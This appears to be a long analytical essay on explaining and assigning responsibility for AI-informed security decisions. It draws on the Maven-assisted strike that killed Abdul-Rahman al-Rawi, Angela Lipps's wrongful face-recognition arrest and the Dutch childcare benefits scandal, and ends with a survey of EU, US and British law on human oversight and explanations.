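In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) warns that plausible explanations can replace evidence in security work and proposes giving people in different roles different views of the same decision.

A reviewer has to decide what to do about one case, often within a minute. She needs the main records behind the flag, their dates, and a clear note of anything missing. A detailed chart of 40 features would probably take up that time without helping her decide. In Minab, "last verified in 2016" might have been more useful than a list of the features that made the site look military, if the database had contained such a date.

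The person being assessed often knows something the agency doesn't. Alek Schott could have explained his overnight trip by mentioning the business meeting, but he needed to know which trip had raised suspicion. Being told that his "travel pattern" was unusual would have left him guessing, and Shapley values would have added little. Some laws give people a right to an explanation, but even one that complies with the law is of limited use if it contains no fact they can dispute.

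An auditor needs to see many cases, including those the system didn't flag. A single explanation can look reasonable even if the system flags one nationality three times as often as another for no good reason. The auditor also needs the results of searches, error rates for different groups, and a record of when the agency changed the model or its threshold. She may also need to run the model on invented travellers who differ in only one respect.

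A court usually asks whether an official had sufficient grounds at the time, so it needs the explanation the official saw, along with the data and model version that produced it. A new explanation from an updated model could give better reasons than anyone had then. The court also needs to know how often such flags are right, which no explanation of an individual score would show. In the earlier example of rare attackers, only one flagged traveller in 112 was a threat.

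### Secrecy

Agencies have good reasons not to disclose everything. If only three people knew about a meeting, an explanation that mentions it could expose an informant among them. An explanation can also help people evade the system. For example, a smuggler who learns that booking earlier would have kept him from being flagged can book earlier next time.

The danger of disclosing a rule depends on how easily people can change the behaviour it measures. A smuggler can easily book early, so disclosing a rule that flags late bookings could make it useless. Building up five years of ordinary border crossings is much harder, even for someone who knows that the system treats them as a sign of low risk. Secrecy also offers limited protection against an organised group, which can send several couriers and see which ones the officers stop.

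Secrecy can hide simple mistakes for years. In 2005, Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, discovered that she was on the US no-fly list when police arrested her at San Francisco airport. The government fought to keep its reasons secret. After a trial in December 2013, a judge found that an FBI agent had put her on the list by ticking the wrong boxes on a form. Finding this error required access to the form rather than an explanation of a complicated model.

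One compromise is to give the person a summary of the reasons. The phrase "security grounds" gives her nothing to answer, but the full file might identify an informant. "You made an overnight trip to a border town in March" could let her respond without revealing who noticed the trip or which other facts the agency considered. In American criminal trials, the government can replace classified material with a summary if a judge finds that the defendant keeps substantially the same ability to defend himself. A summary of a risk assessment needs a similar check, because the agency that writes it has an interest in leaving out its own mistakes.

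Another option is to show the secret material to a security-cleared lawyer who represents the person's interests. Britain has used such lawyers, known as special advocates, since the late 1990s. They can challenge weak evidence and argue for more disclosure, but once they have seen the material they generally can't discuss the case with the person without permission. A special advocate for Schott could have seen the record of his overnight trip without being able to ask him why he went. The two methods work better together. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

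Much of what an auditor learns can be public. For example, a report that 1% of a system's flags lead to the discovery of contraband would help voters judge the system but reveal little that smugglers could use. A confidential audit can examine the rest. Eticas offered the Spanish government a confidential audit of VioGén, so the need to protect the formula doesn't explain why no audit took place.

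### Should high-stakes models be readable?

Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions when they could use readable ones. An explanation that is simpler than the model must sometimes misdescribe it. If the explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, a reviewer can't tell whether the case in front of her is one of the other 10%. The software that produces the explanation can also fail. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a programming error that reversed explanations, so features that raised a score appeared to lower it. The researchers caught it during development.

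Rudin also thinks that, with enough work, people can usually build a readable model that performs about as well as an unreadable one, contrary to the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper on AI in astronomy, points out that this takes a lot of specialist work, and quotes physicists who expect a real loss of performance when they give up neural networks.

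Recent comparisons suggest that the accuracy lost by using a readable model instead of a black box is often small but not always zero. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the best black box had a 91.7% chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, compared with 90.0% for a readable model. The paper concludes that its results lean against Rudin's position but don't settle the matter. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, readable rules added almost no error in the more certain cases, and most of the extra error came from less certain ones. The system passed some unresolved cases to a black box. A security agency could divide its cases in a similar way, but its hardest cases are also the ones in which people most need to understand the result.

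In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that tested performance matters more than explanation in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. If a black box demonstrably makes fewer mistakes than a readable model, choosing the readable model means accepting avoidable harm to the people it misjudges.

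London's argument is weaker in security, because it depends on good tests. A drug trial can follow thousands of patients and count how many recover, but a border agency has no comparable data on attackers. When performance data are thin, experts can also look for faults by reading the model's rules. They might notice that the model adds points for a route only because officers used to search it more. The argument is much stronger for common events such as payment fraud, where banks often learn the outcome.

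Readable models don't necessarily help the reviewer on duty. In experiments published by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in 2021, people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had more information to take in. Readable models may therefore mainly benefit auditors and courts, who have time to study them.

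Rudin's case is strongest for records with a modest number of meaningful entries, such as age, past offences or answers to a questionnaire. Nobody has a short list of rules that can recognise a missile launcher in a satellite image, but an analyst can look at the image and judge for herself, so she has less need to understand the model. She has nothing comparable to look at when a model forecasts what a person will do next. VioGén makes such forecasts with a fairly simple formula, but the formula is secret, so the women whose risk it scores can't read it.

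## Who answers for a wrong decision that an AI system informed?

Finding out why a score was wrong doesn't settle who should answer for it. Suppose a border agency holds a traveller overnight because its software gave her a risk score of 45, and she misses her father's funeral. She has never broken the law. A company that sells travel and address records had mixed up her file with that of a convicted smuggler who has the same name and birthday. At least six people or organisations contributed to the mistake.

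| Contributor | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | About one file in 1,000 mixes up two people | Marked the doubtful files |
| Developer | The model treats every record as correct | Made the model give doubtful records less weight |
| Buyer at the agency | The developer had tested the model only on clean records | Asked for a test on real ones |
| Official who set the threshold | Lowering it from 60 to 40 would add 3,000 flags a year, 2,900 of them on innocent people | Kept it at 60 |
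| Reviewer | The score, and that she had one minute | Asked for the original records |
| Minister | The agency had promised more arrests | Paid for more reviewers |

Any of them might have prevented the detention, but none of them knew everything that made it likely. The data supplier didn't know that officers would detain people because of its records, and the reviewer didn't know that the supplier sometimes mixed up files.

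### Many hands

So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the results. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that investigators give up too easily on holding individuals responsible. He holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act under compulsion or in excusable ignorance.

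All six contributors helped to cause the detention, so who is responsible depends mostly on their excuses. Thompson doesn't accept ignorance as an excuse if it is deliberate or negligent, and an official can be responsible without having foreseen the exact mistake if mistakes of that kind were likely. The buyer should therefore have asked how well the model worked with bad records. The official who lowered the threshold can't claim ignorance of the false flags. The reviewer has the best excuse, although she could have asked for more time.

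Thompson also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. If one official could use it, so could all the others, and nobody would be responsible. He recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It is easier to identify who bought a model without testing it on real records than who caused "a failure of border screening".

Thompson accepts that this method has limits. After a disaster, investigators can assign every individual a fair share of blame and still find that the shares add up to much less than the harm. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the traveller's case is fragmented, so an inquiry would have people to question.

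Inquiries sometimes choose not to question individuals' conduct. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming anyone by name, and one of its chairmen later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, objects that nobody can redesign a job without knowing what the person in it did wrong and what else that person could have done.

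### The responsibility gap and its critics

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. The operator of an ordinary machine controls it because she can learn from the manual what it will do. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict.

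Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes him miss a meeting. The manufacturer built the lift correctly, and nobody programmed it to neglect that floor. Matthias concludes that blaming anyone would be unjust, and that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

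Critics reply that there is no responsibility gap, because the people who chose to install the system, decided what it could do and had the power to switch it off remain responsible for the results. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call this a deflationist view.

The traveller's case mostly supports the critics. If officers hold one in 20 of the 2,900 innocent people overnight, the lower threshold leads to 145 wrongful detentions a year. The official who chose that threshold could have known roughly how many there would be, even though he could not have foreseen that this traveller would be among them. He should have to explain why the extra arrests justified that many wrongful detentions.

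Matthias anticipates part of this reply in a footnote, where he says that a statistical prediction about a machine is no guarantee against its errors and so doesn't help to determine who is responsible. That is reasonable when asking who deserves blame for this traveller's night in a cell, but much less convincing when asking who must justify 145 such nights. Elsewhere he concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a dangerous lift without proper warnings, and that society may accept a risky technology because its benefits outweigh its risks. These concessions support much of the critics' case. They also raise a problem for border screening, because a foreign traveller has no vote in the society that accepted the risk.

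The gap is more plausible in a different version of the example. Suppose her file was correct, but the model had kept learning from search results and had begun to add points for a harmless combination of facts. The agency tested the model every month, as carefully as anyone could reasonably expect, and found nothing wrong. Nobody was negligent, so it would be unfair to punish an official. The agency should still explain what happened and compensate her, because it chose a model that changes itself.

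Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, meaning the duty to prevent harm. The changed example leaves a gap in culpability but not necessarily in public accountability, because a duty to explain doesn't depend on guilt.

Matthias also considers having a human expert check each result and take responsibility for it. He dismisses this as a trivial solution, because his example is a cancer-detection system for places that have no expert. Security agencies usually have a reviewer and often rely on this solution, but it works only if the reviewer can actually check the result.

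### The moral crumple zone

A person who relies on an AI system to make a decision may take the blame for a system she didn't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology's reputation.

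At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. A valve had jammed, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The operators did make the accident worse, but early news reports focused much more on their errors than on the plant's design and management.

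Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the car's automatic braking was switched off. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, who had been looking down before the crash, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that rarely needed intervention, a task that Bainbridge had warned people do badly.

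Elish's concept describes who gets blamed, whereas Thompson and Matthias ask who deserves blame. All three ideas can apply to one case. An inquiry into the traveller's detention could struggle to divide responsibility among six contributors, find that nobody could have predicted part of the model's behaviour, and then hear the minister say that a trained officer made the final decision.

Moral crumple zones don't always form. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the public blamed its software. Elish points out that the press reported these accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects operators to take the blame mainly right after a well-publicised accident.

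### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. In the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, a 20-year-old student named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi heard noise overhead and stepped outside. A missile hit a parked car a few metres away and killed him.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Project Maven's image recognition had helped to identify the targets. The Pentagon separately accepted that the strikes had killed a civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) and The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), both from a joint investigation, combined the two admissions and concluded that al-Rawi appeared to be the first civilian whom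 a military had acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike. However, no official has acknowledged both the death and the use of AI in the same strike.

When the journalists asked, Central Command first replied that there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI in the targeting. It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and says they don't examine the technology behind a strike, so the lack of indication means little. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, told The Independent that the answer implies the military keeps no record of how it assessed its targets. Such records might exist without the spokesperson having seen them, but even then the answer didn't help the family.

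The software's role in this death, if any, is also unclear. If the car was a proper target, the image recognition may have worked correctly, and the question is whether the planners should have expected someone to walk out of a nearby house. If the car was the wrong target, the software may have suggested it, or an analyst may have chosen it without the software's help. Central Command said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of likely civilian harm. That could be true, because a careful attack can still kill a bystander, but nobody outside the military can check.

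The explanations went to journalists, two years after the strike. The family received a two-line letter of condolence that didn't describe what had happened, and they say they received no compensation. Neither report mentions any consequences for an official.

Missing records also prevent researchers from looking for patterns across many strikes. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) gives the figures behind the Somali findings. Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, so deaths per strike rose by about a third. But the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in part of the country shortly before Maven arrived. To separate the effect of the software from that of the policy, researchers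 would need to know which strikes used AI, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In July 2025, police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. She spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home and her car before prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve. Her lawyer had produced bank records showing that she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

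Police in neighbouring West Fargo had found her name. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), they use Clearview AI, a face-recognition service. They searched with the photo on a fake ID that a suspect had used, and passed the result to Fargo at its request. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched with surveillance pictures of the suspect herself. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, pointed out that someone carrying a fake ID is not necessarily the person in its photo.

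The software may therefore have matched the photo correctly. If the fraudsters had copied a picture of Lipps, a match with her would have been accurate but would not have shown who visited the bank. If the photo showed a stranger who looked like her, the match was a false positive. Police have not publicly established which it was.

A Fargo detective did compare the surveillance video with Lipps's driving licence and social media photos. This was weak corroboration, because software that searches a huge collection of faces for similar ones tends to pick out people who would also look like the suspect to a detective. If one adult in a million looked enough like the suspect to convince him, there would be about 260 such people in the United States. Evidence of where Lipps was when the video was recorded would have been much stronger. Her lawsuit also alleges that she and the woman in the video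 differ in build, facial features and tattoos.

West Fargo's police had the same match but decided they lacked the evidence to charge anyone in their own case. This is good evidence that the software did not make the arrest inevitable. Fargo's detective requested a warrant, a prosecutor reviewed the case and a judge approved the warrant. Other decisions lengthened Lipps's detention. Tennessee held her for months over alleged probation violations and her extradition, and a North Dakota court then set bail at $100,000, which she couldn't pay. The jail never told Fargo's police that she had arrived, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). Zibolski said his department could have resolved the matter sooner if the jail had told them.

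Zibolski explained the mistakes at a press conference in March 2026, a week after his department had maintained that it used the right safeguards. He apologised to the public but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He said discipline might not follow, since he had found oversights and a lack of knowledge but no malice. Thompson would want to know whether that lack of knowledge was negligent. Zibolski said of West Fargo's system that "we don't know how it's run", which would have been a good reason to check its result before relying on it.

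The department announced training and a temporary directive. According to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), commanders must approve each search, and detectives may use only state or federal services. These rules would not by themselves make a detective check where a suspect was on the day of the crime.

Lipps is suing the city and the detective for $10 million. The complaint accuses him of failing to investigate after the search, not of running it, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). The city denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). A court can demand evidence and award damages, so she has a stronger forum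 than al-Rawi's family, but so far she has not won any money or a ruling.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks their claims later. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of errors or fraud, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the reviewers received no information about why a score was high. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model had scored applicants partly on whether they were Dutch citizens, and ruled this discriminatory.

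The model helped choose whom officials investigated, but policy determined the consequences. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the costs, officials could reclaim the whole year's benefit, even when only a small part was unproven. Someone who had received €10,000 might have to return all of it because she could not prove that she had paid a few hundred euros. Officials also refused repayment plans to parents whom they accused of intent or gross negligence. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

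The authority also ruined families without using the model. In 2014 it stopped payments to more than 200 families because officials suspected the families' childminding agency. Officials applying the same rules with a fairer model would still have bankrupted parents over small mistakes, though fewer of those parents might have been foreigners. If the rules had been milder, a high score from the original model might have led only to a request for receipts. It is unclear how many of the tens of thousands of victims the model selected.

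Responsibility was divided here too. Politicians had demanded tough action on fraud, parliament had passed a law that left little room for exceptions in cases of hardship, officials applied it harshly, and judges let them. Some people knew this was wrong. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised senior officials in writing that the authority had acted improperly in the childminding case and should compensate the parents. They didn't follow her advice.

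Accountability eventually went much further than in the other two cases. Ministers and officials testified under oath to a parliamentary committee, which reported in December 2020 that the state had done the parents unprecedented injustice. The government resigned a month later. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, and victims became entitled to at least €30,000 each. But the fine moved public money from one part of the state to another, prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next government. Thompson warns that when a leader formally takes responsibility, the search for others who were responsible often stops. In this case the search continued, and a second parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024.

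### Why security makes accountability harder

The person nearest the software did not clearly take most of the blame in any of the three cases. Central Command found no errors by its analysts, and Fargo's police chief attributed his detectives' mistakes to a lack of knowledge. In the Dutch case, parents bore the blame for years. Elish's account may fit plane crashes and nuclear accidents better, because the public hears of them at once and demands a culprit. Security agencies can often keep a mistake out of the news, which protects the reviewer and everyone above her.

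Secrecy can also keep a judge from learning that software was involved, and therefore from asking how reliable its output is. In 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The warrant documents never mentioned the face-recognition match behind the arrest, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Clear View of Police Using AI to Jail an Innocent Woman*.

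Many victims never learn that an AI system informed the decision. Lipps at least knew that police had arrested her, so she could hire a lawyer and look for the cause. Al-Rawi's relatives knew how he died, but nobody outside the military could connect their letter with Moore's remarks about Maven until Airwars tracked the family down online. When Dutch parents asked for their files, the tax authority gave some of them almost entirely blacked-out pages.

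Suppliers are also hard to hold responsible for other reasons. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who observed in 1996 that companies claim ownership of software without accepting liability for it. In standard licences, suppliers still commonly promise little about accuracy and limit damages to roughly the price paid. Such a contract binds only the parties, so it wouldn't by itself stop the traveller at the border from suing the developer. But the agency might be unable to recover its own losses, and a confidentiality clause could make it harder for the traveller to obtain the test results she needs.

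American law gives some security suppliers extra protection. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a company that builds military equipment to reasonably precise specifications approved by the government is generally not liable for a design defect if it warned of the dangers it knew about. The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology, but only for claims arising from an act of terrorism. It might therefore protect a company whose software missed a bomber, but it would not protect one whose software led officers to detain an innocent traveller when there had been no attack.

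Face-recognition companies also commonly tell police that a match is only a lead. This is sound advice, and it places responsibility for the arrest on the police. Robert Dillon of Florida is suing two police departments over an arrest that followed a 93% similarity score, which doesn't mean there was a 93% chance that he was the right man. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* explains that the company Idemia supplied the algorithms, one county's sheriff ran the system and another county's sheriff used it. According to the ACLU of Florida, which represents Dillon, the suspect was a regular at a restaurant five hours from Dillon's home, and the police left this out of their warrant application.

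## What does the law require of police, border and other civil authorities?

When a face-recognition company calls its match "only a lead", it leaves the police to decide how much checking the match needs. The European Union has the most detailed rules on such checks. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on both the "provider" that develops a system and the "deployer" that uses it.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties that matter for security do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market, and the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. Until the duties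 apply, Europeans whom a security system wrongly flags depend mostly on data protection law and three judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

### Which security systems are high-risk

The strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, which Annex III of the Act lists by use. Statewatch's *Annex I* gives five uses for police: assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, lie detection, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing someone's risk of offending, and profiling people during an investigation. The four uses for border agencies are lie detection, assessing the risk a traveller poses, helping to examine visa or asylum applications, and detecting or identifying people. Face recognition at a distance is listed separately.

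An agency can't take an AI system off the high-risk list by adding a human reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". DHS took the opposite approach when it rated some tools as having no impact on rights because a human checks the output.

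How an agency describes its software can matter more. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a set of examples, lists a system as high-risk if it uses number plates and journey times to alert guards to a particular driver. It does not list a system as high-risk if the system uses the same data only to send a vehicle for technical inspection, even if guards routinely check the passengers as well. The San Ysidro alert concerned a car's crossing history, and officers arrested the driver and passenger. A European agency with the same software could argue for either classification.

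The Act may not cover some simple software, because it applies only to software that infers how to produce its output. In *Law Enforcement*, the European Commission describes domestic-violence risk assessment as a "classic example" of a high-risk use, which would seem to include Spain's VioGén, but Spain could argue that a fixed formula does not infer anything. At the border, the Commission would count a rule-based program as part of a high-risk system if AI supplied the group statistics behind its rules.

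The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses them (Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It therefore doesn't apply to an intelligence service that screens passengers only for foreign spies, but it does apply if the police use the same system to find drug smugglers.

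### What human oversight must include

Under Article 14 of the Act, a provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

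These duties come close to meaningful human control, but the one on automation bias is weak. A provider could argue that a warning on the login screen keeps reviewers aware of the danger, and the experiments give little reason to think that awareness is enough. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose an agency's ten trained reviewers each spend five hours a day checking alerts, and together they must check 9,000 a day. That leaves 20 seconds for each alert. A court might well decide that this isn't effective oversight, but the agency could point out that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources.

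Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for the face of a person on a street camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are the bodies most likely to run such searches, are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

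The check may also be easy to pass. According to the Act's explanatory notes, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two people can work for different organisations, one can be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log their verifications. In Angela Lipps's case, West Fargo's police ran the search and a Fargo detective compared her pictures with the surveillance video. If each department had logged a confirmation, the match might have passed a two-person test without anyone checking where she was on the day of the crime. If two people each miss 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only 9% of false matches. But if they look at the same pair of similar faces, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the figure could stay close to 30%.

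Article 26 also sets rules for police who search recorded images. To look for a particular suspect or convict, they need approval from a court or a similar authority within 48 hours at the latest. They don't need approval to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence, which is roughly how Lipps was identified. Police also may not base a decision that harms someone legally solely on a match. The Fargo detective had compared the pictures and a judge had approved the warrant, so this rule might not have protected Lipps either.

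The record-keeping rules look more useful. Police must document each search in the case file and show regulators that record on request. In Randal Reid's case, the warrant papers never mentioned the face-recognition match. A European regulator could find such a search in the file, although Article 26 doesn't entitle the judge or defendant to see that record. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Lipps spent nearly six months in jail, so a force that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have deleted them around the time she got out.

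### Rights assessments, publicity and explanations

Before a public body first uses a high-risk system, Article 27 requires it to assess the effect on fundamental rights. It must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if that harm occurs, including how those affected can complain. It then sends the results to a national regulator. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that this is a minimum and that member states can demand more.

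The public will learn little about the high-risk AI systems used for security. Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to register their high-risk systems in an EU database, but police, migration and border systems go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The authorities that use these systems also don't have to submit a summary of their rights assessment. A journalist will be able to look up the software a city uses to assess benefit claims, but not the software border police use to assess travellers. By contrast, the US Department of Homeland Security publishes an inventory of its AI uses, including 86 in law enforcement, so an agency can disclose that a tool exists without revealing how to evade it.

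Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can restrict the right, and these restrictions are likely to matter most in security cases. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that the right may add little in practice to the one in existing data protection law.

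It is also unclear when this right begins. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies them is in one of the delayed sections. An agency that receives a request today could reply that none of its systems is legally high-risk yet.

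### Passenger data

A 2016 EU directive already sets binding rules for screening air passengers. Airlines send booking data, called passenger name records, to a national unit, which compares them with police databases and with predetermined criteria meant to find unknown suspects. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* notes that someone must individually review every match by non-automated means.

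A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, human review showed that at least five out of six people the software had identified were false matches. It concluded that the system is suitable for its purpose only if the human check works properly.

Arithmetic supports the Court. Of 600 people flagged at that rate, 500 are false matches. If reviewers remove all the false matches, the police receive 100 names. If reviewers remove only 70% of the false matches, the police receive 250 names, and 60% of those are false matches.

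The Court therefore held that having a human reviewer is not enough. Member states must give reviewers clear, precise and objective criteria for verifying a match. Reviewers must keep records, and if their conclusion differs from the software's result, the police must give priority to the reviewers' conclusion. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* points out that affected people must also be able to decide, with full knowledge of the relevant facts, whether to go to court. The authorities don't have to reveal the screening criteria at that stage, but in a court case the judge must be able to examine them, and so must the person unless state security is at stake.

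The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight each one carries, without human intervention or review. EU Reporter's summary of this as a ban on machine learning for passenger data may go too far. The Court gave two reasons. Criteria that change themselves are not "predetermined", and an opaque system can make it impossible to find out why it flagged someone, which undermines human review and the person's right to a remedy. If engineers train a model once, test it and then freeze it, the first reason no longer applies, but the second still does unless people can follow how the model reached its result. Readable rules of the kind Rudin recommends would avoid both problems.

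These error rates are hard to interpret because they come from the reviewers' own conclusions. German officials rejected 59% of their cases in 2025, well below the five in six that the Court cited. The software may have improved, the officials may have become less strict, or Germany may have a different mix of cases.

### When a score is a decision, and what an explanation must contain

The other two judgments are about consumer credit. They interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone.

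In the first case, a bank refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the applicant a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would get no explanation of her score, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

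The same reasoning could apply to a security agency that routinely follows a supplier's score. Spanish police agreed with VioGén's score in 95% of cases, which might suggest that they drew strongly on it, but a court would need to know what the officers did before they agreed with the score.

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the SCHUFA judgment left open how much the person assessed is entitled to know. The Court answered that question in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data.

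Sending the person affected the formula would not be enough, because she probably couldn't understand it. A detailed account of every step would not be enough either. A counterfactual explanation, which tells her how different data would have changed the result, might be enough. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure, so it resembles the arrangements for secret evidence in security cases.

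Police investigating crime come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, so neither credit judgment directly governs them. The directive restricts solely automated decisions in words similar to the GDPR's, so courts could extend the SCHUFA reasoning to it. But its right of access leaves out the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", on which the Dun & Bradstreet judgment is based. A suspect would find that judgment much harder to use as a result.

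Border work falls under both laws. The GDPR generally applies when an officer decides whether a visitor meets the conditions for entry, and the directive applies when the officer is looking for a smuggler to prosecute. One flag can serve both purposes, and the traveller may not know which one the officer had in mind. The passenger data judgment is simpler for travellers because it applies directly to the police units that screen passengers.

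### The United States and Britain

The main rules for American civil agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. The "high-impact" category in DHS's inventory comes from this memorandum. As in the EU's draft guidelines, a system can be in this category whether or not a human oversees the decision. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including police risk assessments of individuals, risk assessments of foreigners seeking to enter the country, and tracking private vehicles over time in public places. The last of these fits the Border Patrol's plate-reader programme better than anything on the EU's list of police uses.

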